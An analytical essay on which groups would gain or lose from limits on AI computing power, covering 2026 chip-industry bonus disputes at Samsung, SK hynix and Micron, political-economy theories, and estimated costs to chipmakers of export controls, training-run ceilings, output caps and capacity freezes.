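Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 142.9 trillion won (about $103 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026). Under a wage deal reached in May, chip workers receive 10.5% of the division's operating profit as a special bonus in shares and another 1.5% in cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung chip workers vote to accept $340,000 average bonus*. One estimate puts profit for the year at 340 trillion won, which would give workers about 41 trillion won on top of their ordinary pay and leave nearly 300 trillion for taxes, new factories and shareholders.

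Shareholders are a much larger and less cohesive group than the workers. Samsung has millions of small investors, and South Korea's public pension fund has long been one of the largest owners of both Samsung and SK hynix. A fall in memory prices would therefore cost many Koreans money, although most would see it only as a worse return on their savings. Foreign investors also own a large part of both companies, but they don't vote in Korean elections.

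Shareholders organised in 2026 to oppose the workers' bonuses. One group threatened to sue Samsung, arguing that the company should not set aside bonuses from operating profit before it had paid taxes and dividends. TechNews' *薪資協議拍板，傳三星電子擬實施 90 兆韓圜庫藏股計畫* (2026) reported that Samsung was planning to buy back 90 trillion won of shares after agreeing to pay staff in stock. If the buyback goes ahead, it should supply shares for the bonuses and please investors.

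The Korean government also gains more than the workers do. The corporate tax it expects in 2027 is several times the combined bonus pools at Samsung and SK hynix, though other companies pay part of that tax. Taiwan's government also gains as a shareholder, since a state fund holds about 6% of TSMC.

Taiwan keeps less of the profit from Micron, the American memory maker. Evertiq's *Micron faces strike threat in Taiwan over bonus dispute* (2026) reports that the company made a net profit of $28.24 billion on revenue of $41.46 billion in one quarter of 2026, and that it has invested about $43.9 billion in Taiwan, its largest manufacturing base. Taiwan receives wages, taxes and orders for local suppliers, but the profits belong to Micron's shareholders, most of whom live outside Taiwan.

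Korean suppliers get a fairly small share of the boom because the chipmakers buy so much abroad. When Samsung signed its wage deal, it also promised a fund of 5 trillion won over five years for suppliers, training and disadvantaged groups. The fund is widely seen as a response to criticism of the bonuses, according to *Unionized workers of Samsung Electronics vote to accept wage deal*, a Yonhap story in the Miami Herald. It averages about 1 trillion won a year, while the special bonus for 2026 alone could exceed 30 trillion won.

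Host regions gain jobs and construction. In March 2026 Micron took over a factory site in Miaoli County in western Taiwan and expected to employ 15,000 people across Taiwan by the end of the year, according to Focus Taiwan's *Micron unveils Miaoli plant; Taiwan workforce bumps to 15,000* (2026). The site should begin large shipments only in Micron's 2028 financial year, so Miaoli's benefit depends heavily on whether AI companies still want so much memory then.

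### Who pays for expensive memory

Samsung is also one of the world's largest buyers of memory, because it makes phones, televisions and home appliances. Its device division made 2.1 trillion won in the first half of 2026, down from 8 trillion a year earlier. Lee reports that higher component costs and weaker profitability hit the division, while the chip division benefited from surging memory prices. Device workers therefore have reason to want cheaper memory, but management has little reason to want it because the company as a whole gained greatly.

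The three big memory makers have passed higher costs on to consumers as well, according to TechSpot's *Micron workers want AI boom bonuses*. A phone maker that sells no chips has no chip sales to offset the higher cost.

For other groups, the evidence of harm is weaker. South Korean car exports have slipped, but this does not show that the chip boom caused the decline. Small firms may struggle to match the pay that chip companies offer. Chip factories and data centers use a lot of electricity. Well-paid newcomers can also push up rents near a plant, as people around Eindhoven, ASML's home region, have complained for years. Households bear these costs, but nobody seems to have added them up for the four economies.

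None of these groups is an obvious ally for people who want to limit computing power. A buyer who pays more for a laptop may not know that AI is the reason. Whether a limit would help that buyer also depends on its design, since a cap on the use of AI chips could make memory cheaper, while a cap on chip production could make it even more expensive.

### The Samsung bonus dispute

Samsung spent most of its history without unions, and a court jailed its board chairman in 2019 for sabotaging them. Its largest union, which organises workers across the Samsung group, grew from about 6,300 members at Samsung Electronics in September 2025 to 76,000 in April 2026, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). That made it the first Samsung union to represent a majority of staff. It attracted members mainly by demanding a larger share of the profits from AI memory,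 after SK hynix promised its own workers a fixed share.

The union planned to strike for 18 days from 21 May 2026, and as many as 48,000 members could have joined, according to The Star's *Micron's Taiwan unions threaten strike over bonus dispute* (2026). The labor minister, Kim Young-hoon, took part in the final talks. The two sides signed a tentative deal on the night of 20 May, about an hour before the strike was due to begin.

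The special bonus has no upper limit and runs for ten years. Staff can sell a third of the shares immediately, another third after a year and the rest after two years, according to Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics wage deal approved with 73.7 percent support, easing strike fears*. Pay also rose by an average of 6.2% across all staff, DW reported.

Samsung shares 40% of the special bonus across the whole chip division and gives the other 60% to individual business units. With annual profit of 340 trillion won, the pool would be 35.7 trillion won, and the shared part would be about 14.3 trillion. Divided among the roughly 77,000 Samsung employees who don't work in devices, the shared part comes to about 185 million won each. This is close to Digital Today's estimate of 180 million won (about $120,000) for chip design and foundry staff, who would get little or nothing from the business-unit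 part. Memory staff would receive about 630 million won (more than $400,000).

Device staff got shares worth 6 million won, about $4,000. The gap of roughly 100 to 1 split the workforce. Members of the two unions that took part in the official vote approved the deal, with 73.7% in favor. Support was 80.6% in the largest union, where most members made chips, and 21.1% in the National Samsung Electronics Union, which had more device staff. A third union, Donghaeng, which mainly represents device workers, had left the joint bargaining team before the vote. In its own unofficial poll, members rejected the deal by 8,909 to 47.

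About 18,000 people then left Samsung's largest union. By 4 June it had 58,270 members, around 6,000 too few for a majority of the company's 128,881 domestic staff. It had held its majority for only about six weeks. Most of those who left worked on devices, but employees in the chip businesses other than memory left the union too, according to *Samsung Electronics’ Super-Enterprise Union Loses Majority Status… 18,000 Members Withdraw* (Kim, 2026).

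Device workers argued that they had helped pay for the chip business when it was losing money. The National Samsung Electronics Union said their division's profits had once served as a common fund for investment in chips, and that the company was now leaving them out of the rewards. By mid-July Donghaeng had 28,569 members, about 55% of the device division, according to South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers* (2026). In August it demanded 1,000 Samsung shares for each device employee, which would have cost the company more than 12 trillion won. Management refused, saying that rewards should depend on each division's results.

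The dispute was still going in December. After a court dismissed Donghaeng's attempt to suspend the deal, members of the National Samsung Electronics Union voted to reject the chip bonus clause and prepare legal action, iNews24 reported on 6 December. More than 96% voted in favor, on a turnout of 55%. All the union's delegates from the chip division resigned in protest. The largest union still considers the deal valid and plans to negotiate alone for 2027. In November, labor officials said workers were forming a sixth union at the company, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026).

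The terms of the bonus give memory workers an unusually direct stake in AI demand. Samsung pays it only if the chip division makes more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028, and more than 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035. Suppose the division would have made 340 trillion won in 2028, but memory prices turn out about half as high as expected, as in the Bank of Korea's slump scenario. With output and costs unchanged, halving prices would halve sales, and because sales are larger than profit, profit would fall by at least 170 trillion won. The division would miss its target, and a bonus of around 630 million won would fall to zero. The shares that workers had not yet sold would presumably lose value too.

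### Similar demands elsewhere

SK hynix made the first big promise in 2025, when it agreed to put 10% of operating profit into bonuses. According to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, the expected 2026 profit of 250 trillion won would create a bonus pool of 25 trillion won, or about 700 million won for each of the company's roughly 35,000 employees. The company then asked to pay 60% of the bonus in shares. Production workers voted that down, and 57% voted to accept half in shares and half in cash.

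SK hynix has avoided a split as deep as Samsung's, probably because it makes little except memory and has no phone division to leave out. Still, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that some workers formed a fourth union to protest the change to shares, and that individual shareholders sued the chief executive for paying the bonuses without their approval. The agreement also lets the company defer up to 3% of wages in a loss-making year, so workers bear a little of the risk of a slump.

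The Samsung deal was only the second time that a major South Korean company had promised workers a fixed percentage of operating profit in writing, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026). Unions in other industries soon made similar demands, mostly at companies that have little to do with making AI chips. Hyundai Motor's assembly workers held a three-day partial strike in July while seeking up to 30% of profit for bonuses. In June, thousands of staff at Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging service, went on strike for the first time. Unions in shipbuilding and telecoms also wanted 30% of operating profit, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026).

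The demands also reached Taiwan, where two unions represented about 12,000 of Micron's 15,000 local workers. The unions pointed to the Korean deals, and one of them rejected a one-off payment and asked for 15% of operating profit every year (Focus Taiwan, *Micron Taiwan union rejects one-time reward package*, 2026). On 21 October the union in Taichung signed an agreement without publishing the terms (AsiaOne, *Micron, Taiwan union sign deal, withdraw from mediation*, 2026). Workers in Taoyuan held a one-day strike the next day, and about 70% of their union's members then voted against the company's offer (EconoTimes, *Micron Taoyuan Union Members Reject Profit-Sharing Proposal*, 2026).

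Private-sector unions in Taiwan are usually weak, so Micron is more of an exception than a typical case. TSMC, which gains far more from AI, has traditionally had no union and shares profits with staff through its own bonus scheme. Workers there who objected to a compute limit would have no existing organisation to speak for them.

In January 2026, ASML announced a plan to cut about 1,700 positions, mostly in management, despite the boom in chips. The Dutch trade union federation FNV wrote to the company in February to ask why the reorganisation was necessary, and workers walked out in March. In May, ASML and the unions agreed on a plan to limit forced layoffs, according to *ASML reaches deal with unions to reduce forced layoffs amid restructuring* (NL Times, 2026). In June, the unions said the company would cut fewer jobs than planned, according to *ASML to cut fewer jobs after talks with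 Dutch unions* (Peverieri, 2026).

Japanese unions usually organise the permanent staff of a single company and cooperate closely with its management, so they could be useful allies for an employer that wanted to oppose a limit on computing power. No dispute like Samsung's seems to have broken out at Tokyo Electron, Advantest or the materials makers, and their unions do not appear to have become a separate political force on AI.

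| Workers | What they won or sought | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, chips | 10.5% of chip profit in shares, if profits meet a target | In force, but a rival union rejects it |
| SK hynix | 10% of operating profit, half in shares | In force, with the scheme due to run until 2034 |
| Micron, Taiwan | 15% of operating profit | One union settled; the other's members rejected an offer in October |
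| Hyundai Motor | Up to 30% of profit | Partial strike in July |
| Kakao | Up to 15% of operating profit | First strike in June |
| ASML, Netherlands | Fewer forced layoffs | Agreed in May |

### What unions have said about limits on AI

Public reports of these disputes contain no statement from the Samsung, SK hynix, Micron or ASML unions on export controls, compute caps or an international pause. A union may have raised the subject privately, or in a local-language statement that attracted little attention. But the unions publicised their views on share lock-ups, bargaining rights and the fairness of bonus formulas in 2026, and they would probably have mentioned limits on AI too if they had seen them as a serious threat to their members.

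Unions can take political positions. In July, Samsung's largest union called on lawmakers to withdraw a bill on paying wages in local shopping vouchers (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics' largest union urges withdrawal of local voucher wage bill*). The union was concerned about its members' pay, which a compute limit could affect far more than vouchers would. A union that noticed this could take up AI policy quite quickly.

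It is less clear that unions would side with their employers. Unions opposed Korean chipmakers when they lobbied in 2024 and 2025 to exempt researchers from the country's 52-hour workweek limit. Unions in other industries want more restrictions on AI. Hyundai's union insists that no robot may enter a factory without its agreement, and a European trade union organisation has asked for laws that give workers a say in how employers use AI. These measures would restrict AI in the workplace without reducing the world's stock of chips. Even so, a national union federation that represents both car workers and memory-chip workers would find it awkward to campaign against limits on computing power.

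Bargaining over AI profits gives workers a stake in continued demand, but it is not a campaign against limits on computing power. The workers with the largest stake are also few. Yonhap put the number in the profitable part of Samsung's chip division at 28,000. Adding SK hynix's staff brings the total to about 63,000, or roughly one South Korean in 800.

### Small groups and concentrated gains

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups in which each member has little to gain. Suppose a limit would cost each of two memory makers $10 billion, and a lobbying campaign against it would cost $20 million. Either company would have reason to pay for the whole campaign, even if the other contributed nothing. If the limit also saved 50 million phone buyers $50 each, they would gain $2.5 billion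 in total, but no single buyer would pay for a campaign to save $50, and each could hope that someone else would.

If this argument is right, policymakers would hear often from Samsung, SK hynix, TSMC and ASML, and hardly ever from phone buyers. Lobbying would be simplest for ASML, which is the only supplier in its market and would receive most of the benefit of its own lobbying. Japan's many smaller suppliers would depend more on trade associations to share the cost.

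The companies have good access to policymakers. Chey Tae-won is chairman of SK Group, which controls SK hynix, and also heads South Korea's chamber of commerce. In July Chey signalled that SK hynix might have to revise its bonuses if they hurt shareholders, suppliers or the wider industry. Foreign business groups speak up too. Before the Samsung settlement, the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea warned that a strike could cause shortages and unstable prices in the world memory market, according to Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics management and union reach tentative wage deal, halt general strike*. A proposal to limit memory production would give the chamber's members much the same reason to complain.

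Olson also explained that large groups usually manage to lobby by building an organisation that offers members something private, such as help with pay, and lobbies on the side. Samsung's largest union fits this well. Tens of thousands of workers joined when it promised them a bonus, and thousands left within two weeks when the bonus went to someone else. A union that depends this much on private benefits could still lobby against a compute limit, but probably only if members could see what the limit would do to their own pay.

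Olson's argument explains which groups can organise but not what they will want, and this is its main weakness here. The memory makers might not oppose a limit that earned them a quota rent (extra profit from restricted supply), and they have already done well despite US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung also has conflicting interests, because its chip division gains from higher memory prices while its device division loses, although the chip division's larger profits make it fairly obvious that its interests would prevail.

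### Governments that need investment

Companies may not need to lobby if the government already fears what would happen to them. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in market economies. Private companies decide where to build factories and whom to employ. A government can forbid an investment but usually can't order one, and voters punish governments when jobs and incomes fall. Officials therefore give companies much of what they want without being asked. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom stressed that the punishment for an unwelcome policy is automatic, because companies invest less.

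If that is right, South Korea and Taiwan would be the most reluctant to accept a limit, because their growth depends so heavily on chips. Their leaders might oppose one even if Samsung and TSMC stayed silent. The lack of a union campaign would also matter less, because officials can read the growth forecasts themselves.

Much evidence suggests that governments worry about chip output. South Korea's labor minister joined wage talks at Samsung, a highly unusual step for a cabinet minister, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). Taiwan's Presidential Office has published remarks looking forward to more investment by Micron. In *美光完成收購力積電銅鑼 P5 廠區* (2026), Micron thanked the economy ministry, the science council, a science park authority and the Miaoli County government for help with its new site. In 2024 the Dutch government promised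 €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and the power grid around Eindhoven after ASML warned that it might expand elsewhere. More recently, the Dutch government objected that a proposed US law on chip exports could harm ASML.

But an international limit would weaken the threat that worries governments most, that companies will move abroad. ASML could warn The Hague about moving because other countries would welcome it. If every major chipmaking country adopted the same cap, ASML would have nowhere better to go. Investment would still fall, and the government would still lose growth and tax revenue, but not to a rival. Lindblom's argument is therefore stronger against a limit that one country adopts alone than against one that all of them adopt together.

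Governments also overrule business quite often. Korean business groups complained in 2026 that a recent change to labor law had given unions too much influence and encouraged strikes. The government's priority was to keep Samsung producing, so it helped broker a deal that gave workers a tenth of the chip division's profits, while shareholders protested. It seems not to have minded much who received the money.

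### Owners whose assets would lose value

Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale developed a third explanation for climate politics in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021). They divide owners into two broad groups. Some hold assets that cause warming, such as oil fields and coal plants, which strict climate policy would make less valuable. Others hold assets that warming threatens, such as houses on a low coast. As the expected losses grow, both groups fight harder, and for some owners the dispute becomes a matter of survival.

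A compute limit would affect chip companies differently depending on what they own and what else they could do with it. A packaging line that serves only AI accelerators would lose most of its value under a strict cap. Micron's new site in Miaoli might too, if it reaches full production just as demand falls. A photoresist plant would be much safer, because factories use photoresist for every kind of advanced chip. Samsung's memory workers also have a stake, since the company now pays part of their income in shares that they can't sell immediately.

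The argument also helps to explain why a company might accept one kind of limit and fight another. When the United States tightened its controls on sales to China in December 2024, ASML (2024) said it did not expect the new rules to affect its long-term demand scenarios. Those scenarios are based on how many wafers the whole world needs, wherever they are made. A cap on the world's production of AI chips would reduce that demand, so ASML's calm response to the controls is a poor guide to how it would respond to a cap.

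In climate politics, owners of property threatened by climate change can push for stricter rules. They have no obvious counterpart in the chip-producing economies. Unrestrained AI may threaten the value of some software companies and the careers of some workers, but these groups have not joined together to ask for less computing power. Device makers come closest, but they want cheaper memory rather than limits on computing power.

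Chip assets are also easier to convert than oil fields, and they lose value quickly. Companies can switch much of their memory and lithography equipment to making chips for other uses. Chipmakers commonly write off new equipment over about five years, because better machines replace it, while an oil field can produce for decades. A sudden cap on computing power could still ruin a company that had just borrowed heavily to expand. With several years' notice, though, the same company could stop ordering AI-specific equipment and use its existing equipment until it wore out, so it would have much less to lose and less reason to fight the cap.

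## What would each kind of limit cost the producers?

Chip producers have little reason to fight a limit on computing power that costs them nothing, and the cost varies enormously with the limit's design. An export control during a shortage might barely affect a company's finances, and a ceiling on chip output could even raise its profits. A freeze on the world's stock of AI chips could eliminate about nine tenths of new sales. The estimates below use published figures where available. Numbers described as invented only illustrate how a mechanism works.

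### Export controls during a shortage

When a government bars a customer, the seller loses the difference between the price that customer would have paid and the price the next customer pays, multiplied by the number of units. If nobody else wants the product, the seller loses the full value of the sale.

Samsung's HBM sales to China in December 2024 came to about $200 a stack. If the next buyer would have paid a hypothetical $190, Samsung would have lost $10 on each of 7 million stacks, or $70 million, which is 5% of the sales at stake. If another buyer had paid $220, Samsung would have gained $140 million from the control.

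Barring one HBM customer would probably cost the memory makers almost nothing while other buyers are waiting to take its share. SK hynix told investors in October 2025 that its HBM had been sold out since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). In April 2026 Samsung said that customers had booked all of that year's HBM and were already ordering for 2027, as Seok reported for Digital Today. By August all three large memory makers had reportedly committed their whole 2027 output of HBM and ordinary DRAM, although *Memory Supply Tightens* attributes this to unnamed industry sources.

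Chipmaking tools look like the opposite case. A Chinese factory that makes ordinary chips uses DUV lithography machines, while the AI boom is usually associated with EUV. Suppose ASML has built a DUV machine to sell for a hypothetical €60 million, and a new rule bars the sale to that buyer. If no one else buys it, ASML loses the full €60 million. If the rule comes before ASML builds the machine, the company avoids the production cost and loses only its gross profit, or about €32 million at its 54% gross margin in the second quarter of 2026.

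But the assumption that nobody outside China wants DUV machines now looks doubtful. China accounted for 42% of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*. ASML (2025) expected much weaker Chinese demand in 2026, which would probably shrink its DUV business. Nine months later, ASML (2026) planned to expand its capacity for immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind, by 30% in 2027, from about 130 a year to about 169, and was considering another 30% for 2028. In October it judged that even this would fall short of demand, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026).

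This is fairly good evidence that other customers would buy many of the barred immersion machines. The evidence is weaker for the older, simpler DUV models, which ASML's expansion plan doesn't mention. ASML's immediate loss would therefore be at most the $9 billion of Chinese sales that a US bill could put at risk. If other customers bought two thirds of those machines at the same price, the loss would be $3 billion. ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, so even the full $9 billion would now be a fifth of its revenue or a little less.

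The next-buyer calculation probably understates the cost. One reason is that China is buying more from South Korea, mostly products that the HBM controls don't cover. Korean exports to China rose 154.3% in the year to November 2026, to $30.62 billion, with strong sales of chips and computers, The Korea Times reported. China accounted for about 31% of the growth in South Korea's total exports over that year.

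A ban on all that memory would be very different from a ban on a few million stacks of HBM. Suppose a company sells 100 units at $10 each, 25 of them to China, and other customers will buy those 25 only if the price falls to $7. The company still sells everything, but its revenue drops from $1,000 to $700 because the lower price applies to all 100 units. In a severe shortage, customers on the waiting list might buy the extra supply at close to the old price. Still, the next-buyer rule is reliable only when the banned quantity is small compared with the market.

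Factories are also much harder to redirect than chips. Samsung invested 465.4 billion won in its memory plant in Xi'an in 2025, 67.5% more than a year earlier, and SK hynix invested 1.02 trillion won in its sites in Wuxi and Dalian, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027*. Together, the two companies invested about $1.1 billion in these plants that year. A control that stopped tools or spare parts from reaching the plants would make them less valuable, even if demand for memory elsewhere was strong.

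The largest cost may come later, if the barred customer finds another supplier and never returns. Suppose a control costs the seller nothing for three years because of a shortage, but then the seller permanently loses $1 billion a year in sales. At a 30% profit margin and a 10% discount rate, the lost profit is worth about $2.3 billion today. In this invented example, the company could report no damage this year and still have a strong reason to object.

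It is hard to say how likely this is for lithography. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers were not a competitive threat, because they had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). heise's *Lithography systems*, from a year earlier, describes Chinese companies as gradually making progress. Tighter controls would supply some of the motivation Fouquet said they lacked, so the present lack of competition offers little reassurance about the long run.

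### A ceiling on the size of training runs

A ceiling on training runs would directly affect only a small part of the market. The best figures come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which compares what three developers spent on research computing with the cost of the runs that produced their released models. For OpenAI, the paper uses an earlier estimate for 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it takes research spending from stock-market filings and estimates the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each model needed.

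That conversion takes three steps. An imaginary model that needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations shows how it works.

- The H800 chip can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at most. At 25% of its peak, it does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ an hour.
- The run therefore needs about 3.4 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $6.7 million.

Denain and Wu varied both the utilisation and the price, since neither is public, and found that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They warn that spending isn't the same as operations performed, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Spending is still the better measure for a chipmaker, which earns the same from selling a chip however much the buyer uses it.

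Epoch AI's central estimates for the five largest developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 38% of the roughly 16 million then in operation worldwide. If half of that went to research, as at OpenAI, and a tenth of the research compute went to final training runs, a rough estimate is that those runs used about 2% of the world's AI compute.

Less favourable assumptions raise the figure only to about 7%. The research share could be 60%, since Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If installation took longer, only 12 million H100-equivalents may have been running. The 7% combines these two assumptions with MiniMax's 22.6%.

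Much larger estimates of training's share usually cover a different set of spending. Futurum (2026), an analyst firm, puts training at 41.4% of spending on what it calls AI platforms infrastructure, and expects that share to fall to 28.3% by 2030. Its training total is only $16.3 billion, a small part of all spending on AI hardware, and includes more than the largest runs at leading laboratories. A ceiling that applied only to those runs would not affect most of this spending.

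Developers would probably also repurpose the chips they could no longer use in giant training runs. They could serve more customers, run more experiments or rent the chips out. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026, so rental demand was strong.

The more serious objection is that training creates the demand for inference. Customers pay for newer models because they can do more, and investors finance data centers partly because they expect models to keep improving. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from a reported $16.3 billion in 2025. If 5% of that $50 billion goes to final training runs, those runs cost about $2.5 billion. But if OpenAI's backers wanted the expansion mainly to get better models, a ceiling on those runs could also threaten much of the $34 billion increase in spending.

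It is unclear how much inference would grow if models were frozen, but that growth matters far more to Samsung and TSMC than the present split between training and inference. Use of existing models could probably spread for years, since most companies are still working out how to use them. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development in September 2026, chip industry sources still expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising, according to *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026). They have an interest in that forecast, but they also lose money if they build factories for demand that never comes.

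A ceiling could also cost producers more over time if the leading laboratories gain a larger share of the market. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. A rule that changed these two companies' spending would then change the whole chip market.

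### A ceiling on yearly chip output

A ceiling on output means producers sell fewer chips but can charge more for each. Whether they gain depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% price rise reduces purchases by 5%, and a 10% cut in supply raises the price by about 20%.

Revenue is price times quantity, so for small changes its percentage change is roughly the sum of the two percentage changes. If quantity changes by q percent, price changes by about −q/e percent. Revenue therefore changes by about

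q × (1 − 1/e).

For a 10% cut, q is −10. The formula gives a 10% rise in revenue if e is 0.5 and a 5% fall if e is 2. If e is 1, the higher price and the lower volume cancel out. The table applies this to an invented market in which chipmakers would otherwise sell 10 million accelerators at $30,000 each, for $300 billion. The results differ slightly from the formula, which doesn't account for the higher price applying to fewer chips.

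| Elasticity (e) | Price after a 10% cut | Revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $36,000 | $324 billion | +8% |
| 1 | $33,000 | $297 billion | −1% |
| 2 | $31,500 | $283.5 billion | −5.5% |

Cutting output is better for profit than for revenue, because making fewer chips costs less. If production costs are 40% of the price and fall in proportion to output, a small cut raises profit whenever e is below about 1.7. But most of a chip factory's costs are fixed once it is built, so the real threshold is probably closer to 1.

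There doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate of e, the price elasticity of demand, for AI accelerators. It is probably low over a few months. The largest buyers are competing with each other, and memory makers have raised prices steeply without running out of customers. A cloud company that sets its annual chip budget in dollars and spends all of it has an elasticity of exactly 1, because a 10% higher price gets it about 10% fewer chips. E should be higher over several years, because engineers learn to do more with each chip and some uses of AI stop being worth the money.

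For the same reason, the formula should not be extended to very deep cuts. With e at 0.5, it implies that halving output would double the price and leave revenue roughly unchanged. A more exact version of the same model, with e constant throughout, implies that the price would quadruple and revenue would double. Nobody knows what buyers would do at such prices, so neither estimate is reliable.

The cost to producers also depends on how the ceiling counts chips. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. If a treaty held the computing power sold each year constant, buyers would therefore spend about 23% less on it every year, unless scarcity pushed prices up. A ceiling that looked harmless in its first year would then steadily shrink the industry. It would also be well below what producers had planned to sell, since the computing power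 of chips sold has been doubling every nine months.

#### Who keeps the quota rent

In the example with e at 0.5, the ceiling raises the price of each of 9 million chips by $6,000. The resulting quota rent of $54 billion goes to whoever holds the right to sell or buy under the ceiling.

If chipmakers receive permits in proportion to past sales, they keep the $54 billion and their revenue rises by 8%. If governments auction the permits, the money goes to treasuries. If cloud companies receive permits to buy, they might still pay chipmakers only $30,000 per chip, and chipmakers' revenue would fall by 10%. Output falls by the same amount in all three cases. A company as dominant as TSMC could probably bargain for part of the $54 billion even when its customers held the permits, but smaller suppliers would find that harder.

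The rent also tends to go to the producers at the step where the limit applies. A ceiling on advanced packaging would make TSMC's packaging lines scarcer and more valuable. It would also reduce the number of HBM stacks that anyone could use, so SK hynix and Samsung would compete for fewer orders. Taiwan could then gain from a ceiling that hurt South Korea, even though both countries help make the same chips.

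#### Japanese cars in 1981

Japan has run a limit of this kind before. In 1981, under American pressure, it agreed to restrict its car exports to the United States, at first to 1.68 million a year. Crandall (1987) explains that such agreements replaced tariff increases that world trade rules then barred countries from imposing on their own. The Japanese trade ministry divided the quota among its carmakers, mostly by past exports. The restraint made Japanese cars scarce, so the companies and their American dealers could charge more and keep the extra money, which would have gone to the US Treasury under a tariff.

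The restraint lasted until 1994, and its value is still disputed. American Compass's *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit* credits it with creating a car industry in the American South. City Journal's *Lessons from Protectionism Past* argues that the costs and who bore them need more attention. American Compass accepts that there were costs but considers them justified by later Japanese investment and 26,600 new assembly jobs.

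Chip producers may learn more from how Japanese carmakers adjusted than from the argument over American welfare. The quota limited the number of cars, so exporters sent better and more expensive ones. Robert Feenstra found in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (1988) that much of the early price rise reflected these improvements. A limit on the number of accelerators would presumably encourage designers to make each one faster and give it more memory, which would benefit South Korea's memory makers. A limit on total computing power would remove much of that opportunity.

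Japanese carmakers also built factories in the United States, whose output didn't count toward the quota. A restriction on Taiwanese chip exports could similarly lead TSMC to move more of its production to Arizona. A worldwide output ceiling would apply there too, so TSMC couldn't avoid it by moving production.

The politics were very different, however. American carmakers and their union wanted protection from Japanese competition. *The Political Economy of U.S. Automobile Protection* traces their campaign back to the mid-1970s and treats regulating that competition as the main part of the industry's trade agenda. Nvidia and the American cloud companies have no comparable wish for fewer Taiwanese chips or less Korean memory. They would be paying the rent, so the producers couldn't count on keeping it unchallenged.

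#### Japanese memory in 1986

The 1986 chip agreement between the United States and Japan is closer to the present case because it concerned memory. American companies had accused Japanese rivals of selling below cost. Under the agreement, the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company's memory chips from that company's costs. Japan's trade ministry monitored exports and in 1987 pressed its chipmakers to reduce production.

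By 1988 memory was scarce and expensive. Japanese chipmakers earned large profits, while American computer makers, who had to buy the chips, complained. The agreement contributed by making it easier for companies to avoid a price war, but demand was also booming and the industry was having trouble moving to a new generation of chips.

Samsung also gained, because the agreement didn't bind South Korea. It could sell at the higher price while expanding as fast as it liked, and it recovered much of what it had lost in its first years in memory. South Korea's present dominance is therefore partly due to a limit on another country's producers. Chinese memory makers could benefit in the same way from any limit that didn't cover them, and the Korean companies would know this from their own experience.

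Memory companies also can't legally agree to such a cut among themselves. US authorities fined Samsung $300 million in 2005 for fixing memory prices, and Hynix, now SK hynix, $185 million. A government ceiling could impose the cut lawfully, but the companies might not welcome one, because they could reasonably expect a government that had just raised memory prices for everyone to scrutinize their profits.

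### A freeze on factory capacity

A freeze would stop chipmakers from adding capacity but let them replace old tools. Yearly tool sales are roughly

(growth rate + replacement rate) × existing capacity.

If capacity grows 20% a year and chipmakers replace 10% of their tools each year, a freeze on capacity removes two thirds of tool sales even though chip production doesn't fall.

When a chipmaker stops expanding, the share of tool sales lost is the growth rate divided by the sum of the growth and replacement rates, so it depends heavily on how long tools last. In the earlier example, with 20% growth and 5% replacement, the loss is 80%. With 10% growth and 10% replacement, it is 50%. All these rates are invented, and lithography machines often last so long that even a 5% replacement rate could be too high.

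Toolmakers have some protection because they also earn money from machines they have already sold. ASML's service and upgrade business brought in €3.29 billion of its €11.66 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). If a freeze removed two thirds of the remaining €8.37 billion but didn't affect services, ASML would keep about 52% of its revenue, a severe loss that the company would probably survive.

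ASML would have good reason to care whether a treaty froze the number of machines or wafer output, because much of its service income comes from upgrades that let an existing machine process more wafers. A freeze on the number of machines would make those upgrades more attractive, while a freeze on wafer output would prevent many of them.

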